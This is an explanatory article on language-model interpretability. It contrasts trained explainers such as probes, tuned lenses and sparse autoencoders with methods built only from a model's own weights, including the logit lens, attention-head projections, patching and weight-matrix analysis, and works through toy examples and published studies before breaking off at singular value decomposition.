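# Trained explainers versus explanations built only from a model's own weights

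## How a language model computes, and what it means to train an explainer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Today it mainly studies large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in a text and compute a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers choose how a model is trained but not what it learns, and the finished model is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers who want to know what a pattern of those numbers stands for have two broad options. They can train a second system to translate the pattern, or they can use only the matrices and derivatives that the model already has. A known weakness of the first option is that the translation may include something the second system learned on its own. The known weakness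 of using only the model's own parts is that researchers may apply a matrix where it isn't valid.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, every digit is a separate token. Given the prompt "327+471=", the model should therefore produce "7", the first digit of 798, at the position of the equals sign.

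The model begins by replacing each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from its embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers for each vector. At this stage, the vector at the equals sign encodes little besides the equals sign itself and has no information about either addend.

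This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after L layers is a plain sum:

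h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of component in each layer. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token position.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn the residual stream at every position into two short vectors, a query and a key, often of 64 or 128 numbers each. The head takes the dot product of the query at the equals sign with the key at each position up to that point, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and applies the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix W_V determines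 what information it takes, and the output matrix W_O converts the weighted mixture back to full length so that the head can add it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head takes information from is therefore separable from what it carries over. In the addition prompt, attention heads must bring the digits of 327 and 471 to the equals sign, because no other component connects positions.

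Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. Each multiplies the stream by a matrix W_1 that expands it, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function such as setting all negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W_2 that restores the original length. The nonlinear step matters for arithmetic because whether a column of digits carries depends on a threshold, which no weighted sum can express. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) report in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* that earlier studies of transformers traced the computation of arithmetic results to the last MLP layers.

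After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "7" has the highest probability if the computation has gone right.

### Concepts as directions

An individual number in the residual stream need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would give a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions. A concept corresponds to a direction u if activations shift along u when the concept is present. The dot product u·h then measures how strongly the activation h expresses the concept. An early example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

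It is still an open question how widely networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version has support from many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness and latitude, but it is hard to falsify and doesn't predict whether another concept or another model will fit the pattern. Researchers therefore have to test their interpretation of each direction in the model where they found it.

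A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with d, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can use these extra directions. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored additional features in overlapping directions. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

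The cost is interference. Suppose an activation contains two concepts with unit directions u and v, at strengths a and b, so that h = au + bv. Reading the first concept gives

u·h = a + b(u·v)

and the second term is an error. With an overlap u·v of 0.1 and b = 10, the reading along u is 1 even when the first concept is absent. Guha estimated how much incidental overlap models tolerate from the similarities between token embeddings, and found values below 0.1 in a large class of mostly wider models. (Whether the same tolerance holds for concepts deeper in the network is an assumption.) A model can afford such errors if the two concepts are seldom active together. Nor is every overlap an error, since related concepts may share part of a direction because they share part of their meaning.

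Researchers have extracted millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose residual stream has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because the extraction methods can return interpretable directions even where no superposition exists. If the hypothesis holds, a model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so a vector can be decomposed into them in many ways, and any explainer needs something outside the vector to choose one.

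### From fitting nothing to fitting a language model

Explainers differ in how much of that choice they learn. A trained explainer has parameters of its own, which its makers fit by minimising a loss (a numerical measure of error) on the activations of the target model, the model they want to explain. A weight-only explanation comes from the target model's existing weights and adds no fitted parameters. Several of the methods on both sides are lenses: they turn an activation from any layer into a ranked list of tokens. From least fitted to most, the main methods are these:

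| Method | How it works | What it is fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Multiplies an activation from an earlier layer by W_U, as if it were the last | Nothing |
| Jacobian lens | Averages the model's own derivatives to estimate which tokens an activation makes more likely, now or later | Nothing; the average runs over 1,000 prompts |
| Probe | Predicts one chosen property from an activation, usually through a linear map | Labels |
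| Tuned lens | Applies a learned linear map and offset to the activation before W_U | The model's own final output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary | Reconstruction of the activation |
| Transcoder | Imitates a layer through a sparse dictionary, so that it can stand in for the layer | The layer's output |
| Language-model explainer | Takes an activation as input and describes it or answers questions about it | Example questions and answers, in the common design |

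The Jacobian lens is a borderline case of a weight-only explanation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026. For each layer, the lens uses one matrix, the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at that layer. The matrices depend on which prompts are chosen, but the lens still counts as weight-only because no training adjusts them to minimise a loss or produce good-looking answers.

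Even a fitted linear map adds many parameters. A full map with an offset has d² + d parameters (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*), so for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a single layer's lens adds about 16.8 million. What the map is fitted to matters as much as its size. A probe needs labelled examples for each property, so its maker must think of the property in advance. A tuned lens needs no labels because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, but this rewards it for anticipating that prediction whether or not the activation at that layer already represents it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor predictions. It is trained to produce a compact, accurate copy of the activation, which doesn't require explaining what the model does with it.

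The amount a method trains is also an imperfect guide to its flexibility. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, inserts an activation into a prompt designed to make the model put the activation into words. It trains nothing, but its decoder is an entire language model, which can use everything it learned in its own training to fill out the reply.

### Decodable, used, faithful

Suppose an explainer returns "798" from the activation at the equals sign. That result could support three claims of very different strength.

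The weakest claim is that the sum is decodable, meaning that some function recovers it from the activation. A probe establishes this if it succeeds on problems it has not seen. The next claim is that the model uses the sum, meaning that later layers depend on it to produce the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes the two claims, because information that a probe can decode may still be in a form that later layers cannot use. To establish use, researchers need a causal test: they change the activation along the proposed direction and measure whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The strongest claim is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model produces its output. A causal test on the stored sum would give the same result for two models that both depend on a stored 798, even if one had added digit by digit and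 the other had combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

Researchers have often treated a good probe score as evidence of more than a property's readability. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, listed interpretations that went as far as explaining how the network achieves its behaviour.

A model may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, for the capital of the country in which a named city lies. The model answers without writing the country. At the last token of the prompt, a probe identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole activation there with one from a prompt about a different country did not change the answer. At an earlier position, swapping only the part of the activation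 that encodes the country redirected the answer in more of the prompt pairs than swapping a random part did, by 79 percentage points. The probe alone could not have shown that the swap would affect the answer at one position and not the other.

Causal tests also have limits. If erasing a piece of information doesn't change the model's answer, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the answer another way. Even the most detailed accounts, which trace a behaviour through a circuit (a small set of connected components), are faithful only to a degree. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

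### The explainer that adds, and the explainer that misses

A flexible explainer may supply the answer itself. Return to the activation at the equals sign, and suppose that the model has copied both addends there and done nothing more. In the simplest case it stores them along two perpendicular unit directions, so that h = au + bv, with a = 327 and b = 471. A probe trained on correct sums can then learn the single direction u + v, and

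(u + v)·h = a + b = 798

The probe scores perfectly, but the addition happened in the probe, and the model may never perform it. Preferring simple probes reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because this probe is linear, the simplest kind. At the other extreme, Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, to any algorithm the researcher chooses.

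Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B to check whether probes that read out a sum are doing the addition themselves. They trained probes with one hidden layer to read the addends' digits at layer 5 of 26, and these were right 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Probes for the first digit of the correct sum passed 90 per cent only in the deepest layers. The argument is that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as both addends were readable. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that the model contributes something between layer 5 and the end. The sum probes learned from only 560 problems, which may be too few to learn three-digit addition from scratch, and later layers may rearrange the addends into a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

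The more capable an explainer is, the more reason there is to suspect that its answers come from its own knowledge. A language model that receives an activation may reconstruct the prompt from it and then answer from general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the prompt's text matched or beat explainers given activations on a standard set of tasks.

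The opposite risk with a rigid explainer is that it misses or misreads what is there. In the same addition study, a probe that modelled the digit as a quantity increasing along one direction failed at every layer of Gemma. A probe with two directions, which modelled the digit as an angle on a circle, reached about 92 per cent in the last layers. The second probe is barely larger than the first, but it has the right shape. The wrong choice of labels can cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 study of a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 per cent and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.

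Weight-only methods are more exposed to this than most, because they have no training step that could find the right shape. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, and its output in early layers is mostly unreadable. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, but in its basic form it reads out only single tokens. If the vocabulary splits "photoperiodism" into pieces, the concept could show up as "photo", which a reader would reasonably take as a reference to cameras.

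Training does not solve the problem either. Merin tested whether probes could read a digit that was merely copied from a word problem, at the last token of the prompt, in four models. Standard probes trained on a few dozen kinds of problem were right 12 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The best result, after about 45,000 training questions, was 52 per cent. Merin then compared prompts that differed in that one digit and subtracted what they had in common. With this change, the same kind of probe averaged 79 to 88 per cent in three of the models and higher in the fourth.

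## The case for projecting activations through the model's own weights

A probe trained on sums can learn to add, whereas the model's own training has already fixed every entry in the unembedding matrix W_U. If W_U turns an earlier activation into "Paris", no one adjusted the matrix during the study to make that answer more likely. Researchers who favour this approach argue that the model already contains the rule for reading its own vectors, so applying that rule adds no new knowledge of the task.

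*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, passes through English when it translates from French to Chinese. It projects activations through the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U, instead of using a tuned lens, because a tuned lens could hide the English step. If an intermediate activation stood for "flower" and the model went on to answer "花", a tuned lens would learn to turn the first into the second, and "flower" would not appear in the readout. W_U is also more practical than a probe because it can return any token in the vocabulary and needs no labels.

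### The logit lens

The simplest of these readouts is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. (A logit is a token's score before softmax.) After its last layer, L, the model computes

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

Here norm is a rescaling step. In Llama models it divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the last vector can be split at any earlier layer ℓ:

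h_L = h_ℓ + (updates from layers ℓ+1 to L)

Setting those updates to zero gives the logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The readout is exactly the prediction the model would make if every layer after ℓ added nothing to the residual stream. The additive design is also a reason to expect readable results. A layer with little to contribute can leave the stream almost unchanged, and directions then tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

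Pettyjohn and colleagues write the logit lens and its trained relatives as one formula, softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)). The logit lens sets A to the identity matrix and b to zero, while trained lenses learn both. Chen et al. (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, derive the logit lens as a special case of a method for splitting a model's computation into separate paths. The method generalises the Taylor series and, according to a preprint of the work by Chen, Xu and colleagues, needs no data or training.

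A toy model with two dimensions and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first number in the residual stream encodes meaning (positive for flowers, negative for stones) and the second encodes language (positive for French, negative for English). W_U has one row per token:

| Token | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| flower | 2 | −1 |
| fleur | 1 | 2 |
| stone | −2 | −1 |

The prompt calls for a French word. Halfway through the model, the activation is (3, 0). Its root mean square is 2.12, so with all gains equal to one, norm turns it into (1.41, 0). The dot products with the three rows are 2.83, 1.41 and −2.83, and softmax converts them into 80 per cent for "flower", 20 per cent for "fleur" and almost nothing for "stone". Then an MLP adds (0, 3). The final vector is (3, 3), which norm turns into (1, 1). The dot products are now 1, 3 and −3, and softmax gives "fleur" 88 per cent.

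The intermediate activation's language coordinate was exactly zero, so the activation was no more English than French. "Flower" came first only because its row has the larger meaning component. Someone looking only at the readouts would wrongly conclude that this model picked an English word and then translated it.

### Dividing the final score among components

Direct logit attribution, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, applies W_U to the output of each component separately. Let w_t be the row of W_U for token t, with the gains multiplied in, let c_i be the vector that component i adds to the stream, and let s be the root mean square of the final stream. The score of token t is then a sum with one term for the embedding and one for every attention head and MLP:

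score(t) = (w_t·c_0 + w_t·c_1 + w_t·c_2 + …) / s

In the toy model, suppose that the embedding supplied (1, 0) and an attention head added (2, 0) before the MLP added (0, 3). The final stream has s = 3, and the scores divide as follows:

| Component | Score for "fleur" | Score for "flower" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Attention head | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
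| MLP | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the last column is the relevant one. The MLP accounts for the whole preference for French, and the other two components push towards "flower".

The shares add up exactly, but they don't predict what would happen if a researcher removed a component. Removing the MLP would change s, and therefore every other share. Direct logit attribution also leaves out indirect effects. In a real model, some attention head probably has to move the information that the answer should be in French to the position where the MLP can use it. If that head writes in directions that don't affect W_U's output, its share is zero, even though the model would have answered in English without it.

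### Reading an activation through attention heads

W_U converts an activation into scores for the next token. Attention heads use activations for other purposes, and researchers can project activations through their matrices too. Multiplying an activation h by a head's value matrix and then its output matrix, W_O W_V h, gives the vector the head would output if it attended only to that activation's position. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used this method to separate a word's meaning from its spelling in Llama-2-7B.

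They first needed to know which heads carry meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) had already ranked the heads with a causal test. Each prompt contained random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and then repeated the sequence up to and including "w". The researchers replaced the first copy with unrelated tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then restored one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the second "w", and measured how much more likely "ax" became at the next position. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead is probably carrying the whole word. They averaged the results over 1,024 names and phrases to give each head a concept-copying score, and used a similar test with random tokens to find the heads that copy text literally.

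Concept heads and token heads have different functions. Disabling the concept heads in Llama-2-7B impaired performance on translation and synonym tasks but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Disabling the top 32 token heads made the model paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word.

For the readout, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads:

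L = Σ W_O W_V

They tested this map on analogies. They took the activation for "Athens", subtracted the one for "Greece", added the one for "China", and checked whether "Beijing" was the nearest of all the words in the task. Raw activations gave the right answer 47 per cent of the time, and multiplying them by L raised this to 80 per cent. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five worked examples. A second map, built from the token heads, did better on word forms, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing".

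The likely reason is that a raw activation for "Athens" also encodes its spelling, its capital letter and much else, which subtraction doesn't cancel cleanly. The heads' matrices filter most of this out. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the map's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy. Summing the matrices of all the heads, instead of only the chosen ones, worked less well on most tasks but equally well on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. No such map can work for opposites, because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible".

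Choosing heads is arguably a form of training, but it allows very little freedom. Specifying 80 of the model's 1,024 heads takes about 400 bits, whereas a full linear map of this width has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The ranking also came from a copying task, so the heads weren't chosen for being good at analogies. A larger drawback is that researchers have to run causal experiments for each kind of information and each model. The groups of heads may also not separate cleanly. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the token heads damaged translation as well.

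### Letting the model continue from the activation

Untrained patching reuses much more of the model than a few matrices. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position, then runs a second prompt with a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and lets the model continue the text. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is", with X as the placeholder, the model should name a capital when the saved activation represents a country. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved activation goes into the last layer, where only the norm and W_U are left to act on it.

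The second prompt can elicit a description instead of a word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations from the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and inserted them into a prompt that listed names with short descriptions. Activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, and layer 6 a description of Diana herself, with dates. The model seems to have processed the phrase from its last word backwards. A logit lens is poorly suited to showing this because it decodes activations as next-token predictions, while the early layers are still processing the input.

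Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time. They worked with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, inserted the activation at layer 3 in place of five placeholder tokens, and had the model summarise the "message". But the model tends to keep writing. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain all of that or only the mountain. SelfIE therefore gives each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. If the model would have continued "Mount Everest is a popular" with "tourist" anyway, "tourist" scores close to zero.

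The argument for W_U carries over to patching only in part, because the layers after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Their procedure guarantees only that nothing more from the source prompt can enter. The relevancy score doesn't show whether the later layers added information. If a prompt about currencies produces "yen", the score will be high whether the activation contained the yen or only Japan, because in both cases the insertion changed the answer. A correct reply therefore shows that the model's later layers can get from the activation to the answer in the new prompt, but not that they did so in the original one.

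The second prompt can also interfere. If the researcher overwrites the placeholder at a late layer, the model has already processed the placeholder in all the earlier layers, and later words can still draw on the results of that processing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this as a reason their descriptions became less accurate after about the fifth layer.

### Other coordinates, hidden directions and single tokens

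The most common objection to the logit lens is that earlier layers may use different coordinates from the final layer. A model could rotate its residual stream at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, and it would produce the same text while the lens returned nonsense for the layers in between. Real models probably do something milder. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. It also reported that the output is hard to interpret even where the lens appears to work, partly because of representational drift, in which the model represents features differently from layer to layer.

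One reply is that a complete failure is easy to notice. In the first half of Llama-2's layers, Wendler and colleagues found a nearly uniform distribution over tokens, with about 14 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 15. This reply is fair for severe mismatches but weak for mild drift, which could give a confident reading of the wrong word. A better reply is that the model's own parts can supply a correction, as they do in the Jacobian lens. Patching offers another correction because it can insert an activation at a layer before the last. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched activations from four models into a prompt that repeats words, and from layer 10 on this recovered the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens did.

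Even with the right coordinates, W_U picks up only what bears on the next token. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations of the largest Llama-2 model align with the rows of W_U, on a scale where a typical row scores 100 per cent. The activations stayed near 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30. Much of the rest of each activation may be context that later layers need, which the logit lens can't show, so the model may still be using a concept that is missing from the readout.

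The restriction to single tokens is harder to avoid. Wendler and colleagues worked around it by using only words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, which left them with 139 words. Patching removes the restriction by producing whole sentences, but it gives a weaker guarantee about where their content comes from.

### Do models think in English?

The best-known finding from the logit lens is also the most disputed. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four examples of French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word. In the 80-layer version, the lens found no likely answer in the first 40 layers, favoured the English translation from layer 41 to layer 70, and switched to Chinese in the last ten. The researchers proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, not that the model translates into English first. They suggested that these concepts lie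 closer to English words because about 90 per cent of the model's training text was English. The toy model above works the same way.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They let four models write freely in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four, and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than function words.

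Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the opening notes of a course on interpretability, lists several reasons for doubt. W_U was trained mostly on English, so it may map almost any vector onto English tokens. The pattern could also come from how the vocabulary splits words. And the readout alone gives no evidence that the model uses the English it seems to contain.

The first doubt is too broad as stated. A general preference for English tokens can't explain why the *correct* English word appears, or why it appears only in the middle layers when the same matrix is applied to every layer. But a narrower version of the doubt remains, because W_U may rank the English word first even for a concept that belongs to no language, and the logit lens cannot distinguish that from a concept stored in English.

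How the vocabulary splits words explains part of the pattern. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose in the readout as early as English. English rose first when the word was French, German or Russian, languages in which many of the words take several tokens. But English also rose first when the model translated into the same single-token Chinese words, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

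The intermediate language also isn't always English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the start of models' written reasoning. In CAT-Thinking, the tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers on, even for a question in English, and Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese tokens. So not all models pass through an English stage. W_U could still be biased, though, because each model's matrix was trained on the same text as the rest of the model.

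Causal tests are more informative, but their results are mixed. Schut and colleagues tried to steer models towards a topic by adding a vector to their activations while the models wrote in a language other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. This is consistent with an English-centred space, but models may simply represent topics more cleanly in the language they handle best. By contrast, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) transferred activations between translation prompts with different languages and found evidence for concepts that belong to no language. Feucht, Todd and colleagues did something similar with individual heads. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese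 prompt. The model then tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese, which shows that the heads' outputs transferred the word's meaning without changing the output language.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares the logit lens with a causal test. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic script stayed at or below 10 per cent until layer 23 and reached 97 per cent by layer 33. Swapping activations between prompts gave mostly the same timing. A swap takes effect through the model's own later layers, so a bias in how W_U reads the middle layers can't be the only cause. The paper interprets the results as showing that the middle layers default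 to English and other well-represented languages in Latin script before the target language takes over. The source text in these examples was also in English, which may account for some of the effect.

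## The case for analysing the weight matrices themselves

Every lens in the previous section needs an activation, which requires running the model on some text. The weights are the same whatever the text is, and they determine the model's output for every possible prompt. An explanation that follows from the weights alone therefore doesn't depend on which texts a researcher sampled.

A second argument for studying weights is that activations are intermediate results, and knowing a result doesn't explain the calculation behind it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares activations to a model's thoughts and weights to the code that produces them. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that sparse autoencoders describe which features are present but not how the network forms or uses them. They also hope that studying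 weights will lead to safety guarantees, since a researcher might be able to prove a limit on how much the weights left out of an explanation could change the output.

The drawback is that the weights alone don't show which of their possible operations the model ever uses. A weight matrix will transform any vector, but the model's real activations occupy only part of the space. Most of the methods below therefore also use data at some point.

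### Two matrices for each attention head

The standard way of reading a head's weights comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework. A head's four matrices act in pairs. Before scaling, the score that position i gives to position j is:

(W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) = h_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_j

The product W_Qᵀ W_K therefore determines where the head looks. The product W_O W_V, which the previous section applied to activations, determines what it moves. The products are easier to interpret than the four separate matrices. In the basic design, rotating all the queries and keys together would change every entry of W_Q and W_K but none of the scores. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, which gives a different version of W_Qᵀ W_K for each distance between tokens.)

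To do without activations, researchers apply W_O W_V to the embedding e_s of a token s and compare the result with w_t, the row of W_U for a token t:

M(s, t) = w_t · (W_O W_V e_s)

If we ignore the rescaling step, this is how much the head raises the score of t when it attends to s. M is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and two dimensions. The first number is 1 for France and −1 for Egypt, and the second is 1 for a country and −1 for its capital. "France" is then (1, 1), "Paris" (1, −1), "Egypt" (−1, 1) and "Cairo" (−1, −1), and W_U uses the same four vectors. If W_O W_V is the identity matrix, M looks like this:

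| Head attends to | France | Paris | Egypt | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cairo | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, which is the sign of a copying head. A different head might keep the first number and reverse the sign of the second. Its row for "France" would be 0, 2, −2, 0 and its row for "Egypt" would be −2, 0, 0, 2, so it would map each country to its capital.

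### Inferring what a head does

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries for each head, so researchers must choose which ones to look at. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, defined an operation as a list of word pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the top k entries in the first word's row. For most operations k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. They counted a head as implementing an operation if its score reached 15 per cent, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They scored the heads of six models on 20 operations without running the models.

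They then ran the models to check the scores, testing, for example, whether a head's output promotes "London" when the prompt is "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, scores from the weights correlated at 0.85 with scores from such prompts for capital cities, and at 0.71 to 0.95 for most operations when each head could attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, the correlation for giving a word's last letter dropped from 0.67 to 0.36, so some heads evidently do different things in different contexts.

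A causal test gave stronger evidence. Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads with the highest scores for an operation and compared the damage with that from switching off randomly chosen heads. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B, an open-weight model:

| Operation | All heads on | High-scoring heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
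| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying any token | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Accuracy on unrelated tasks mostly remained stable, although removing the comparative heads lowered it from 0.92 to 0.63. The experiment switched off as many as 150 heads at a time, so it shows that the group selected from the weights contains the necessary heads, but not that every head in the group is necessary. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

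The method also found heads that text-based searches had missed. Earlier studies had traced how GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium handle a few kinds of prompt and had identified heads that copy names or supply capital cities. Elhelo and Geva recovered all of these heads from the weights, along with 25 more in the small model and 46 more in the medium one that do similar things. The extra heads may play no part in the prompts that the earlier studies used, and one would expect a limited sample of text to miss some heads.

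The method uses only W_O W_V, so it can predict what a head would write on attending to a word, but not when the head would attend to it. It is also limited to operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, and it finds few operations in early layers, which may not yet work in terms of output words.

Elhelo and Geva also searched for operations they had not listed in advance. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens that W_O W_V amplifies most, looked up the top five entries in each token's row, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads, including one that maps a period of time to a longer one (day to month, month to year). Its decisions about whether a pattern existed matched human judgement in 80 per cent of the cases checked.

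Here a language model supplies the description, but the token lists limit what it can plausibly say. Without them, it may rely on memory. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no class names. One network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Claude correctly worked out from the last layer that the ten outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and so got them wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs, but they show that an explainer given only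 weights can still add outside knowledge.

### Token lists for MLPs, and singular vectors

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

W_2 f(W_1 h) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + …

Here f is the nonlinear function, v_i is the i-th column of W_2, and a_i is the activation of the i-th neuron. The columns don't depend on the prompt. Multiplying a column by W_U, as the logit lens does with an activation, gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes whenever it is active. Geva and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts that people can recognise from these lists. If a list began with "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the neuron would presumably promote weekdays, but the list wouldn't show when, because that depends on a_i.

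Neurons and heads are the units that a model's designers chose, and the model may not divide its work along the same lines. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds other units by rewriting any matrix as a sum:

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

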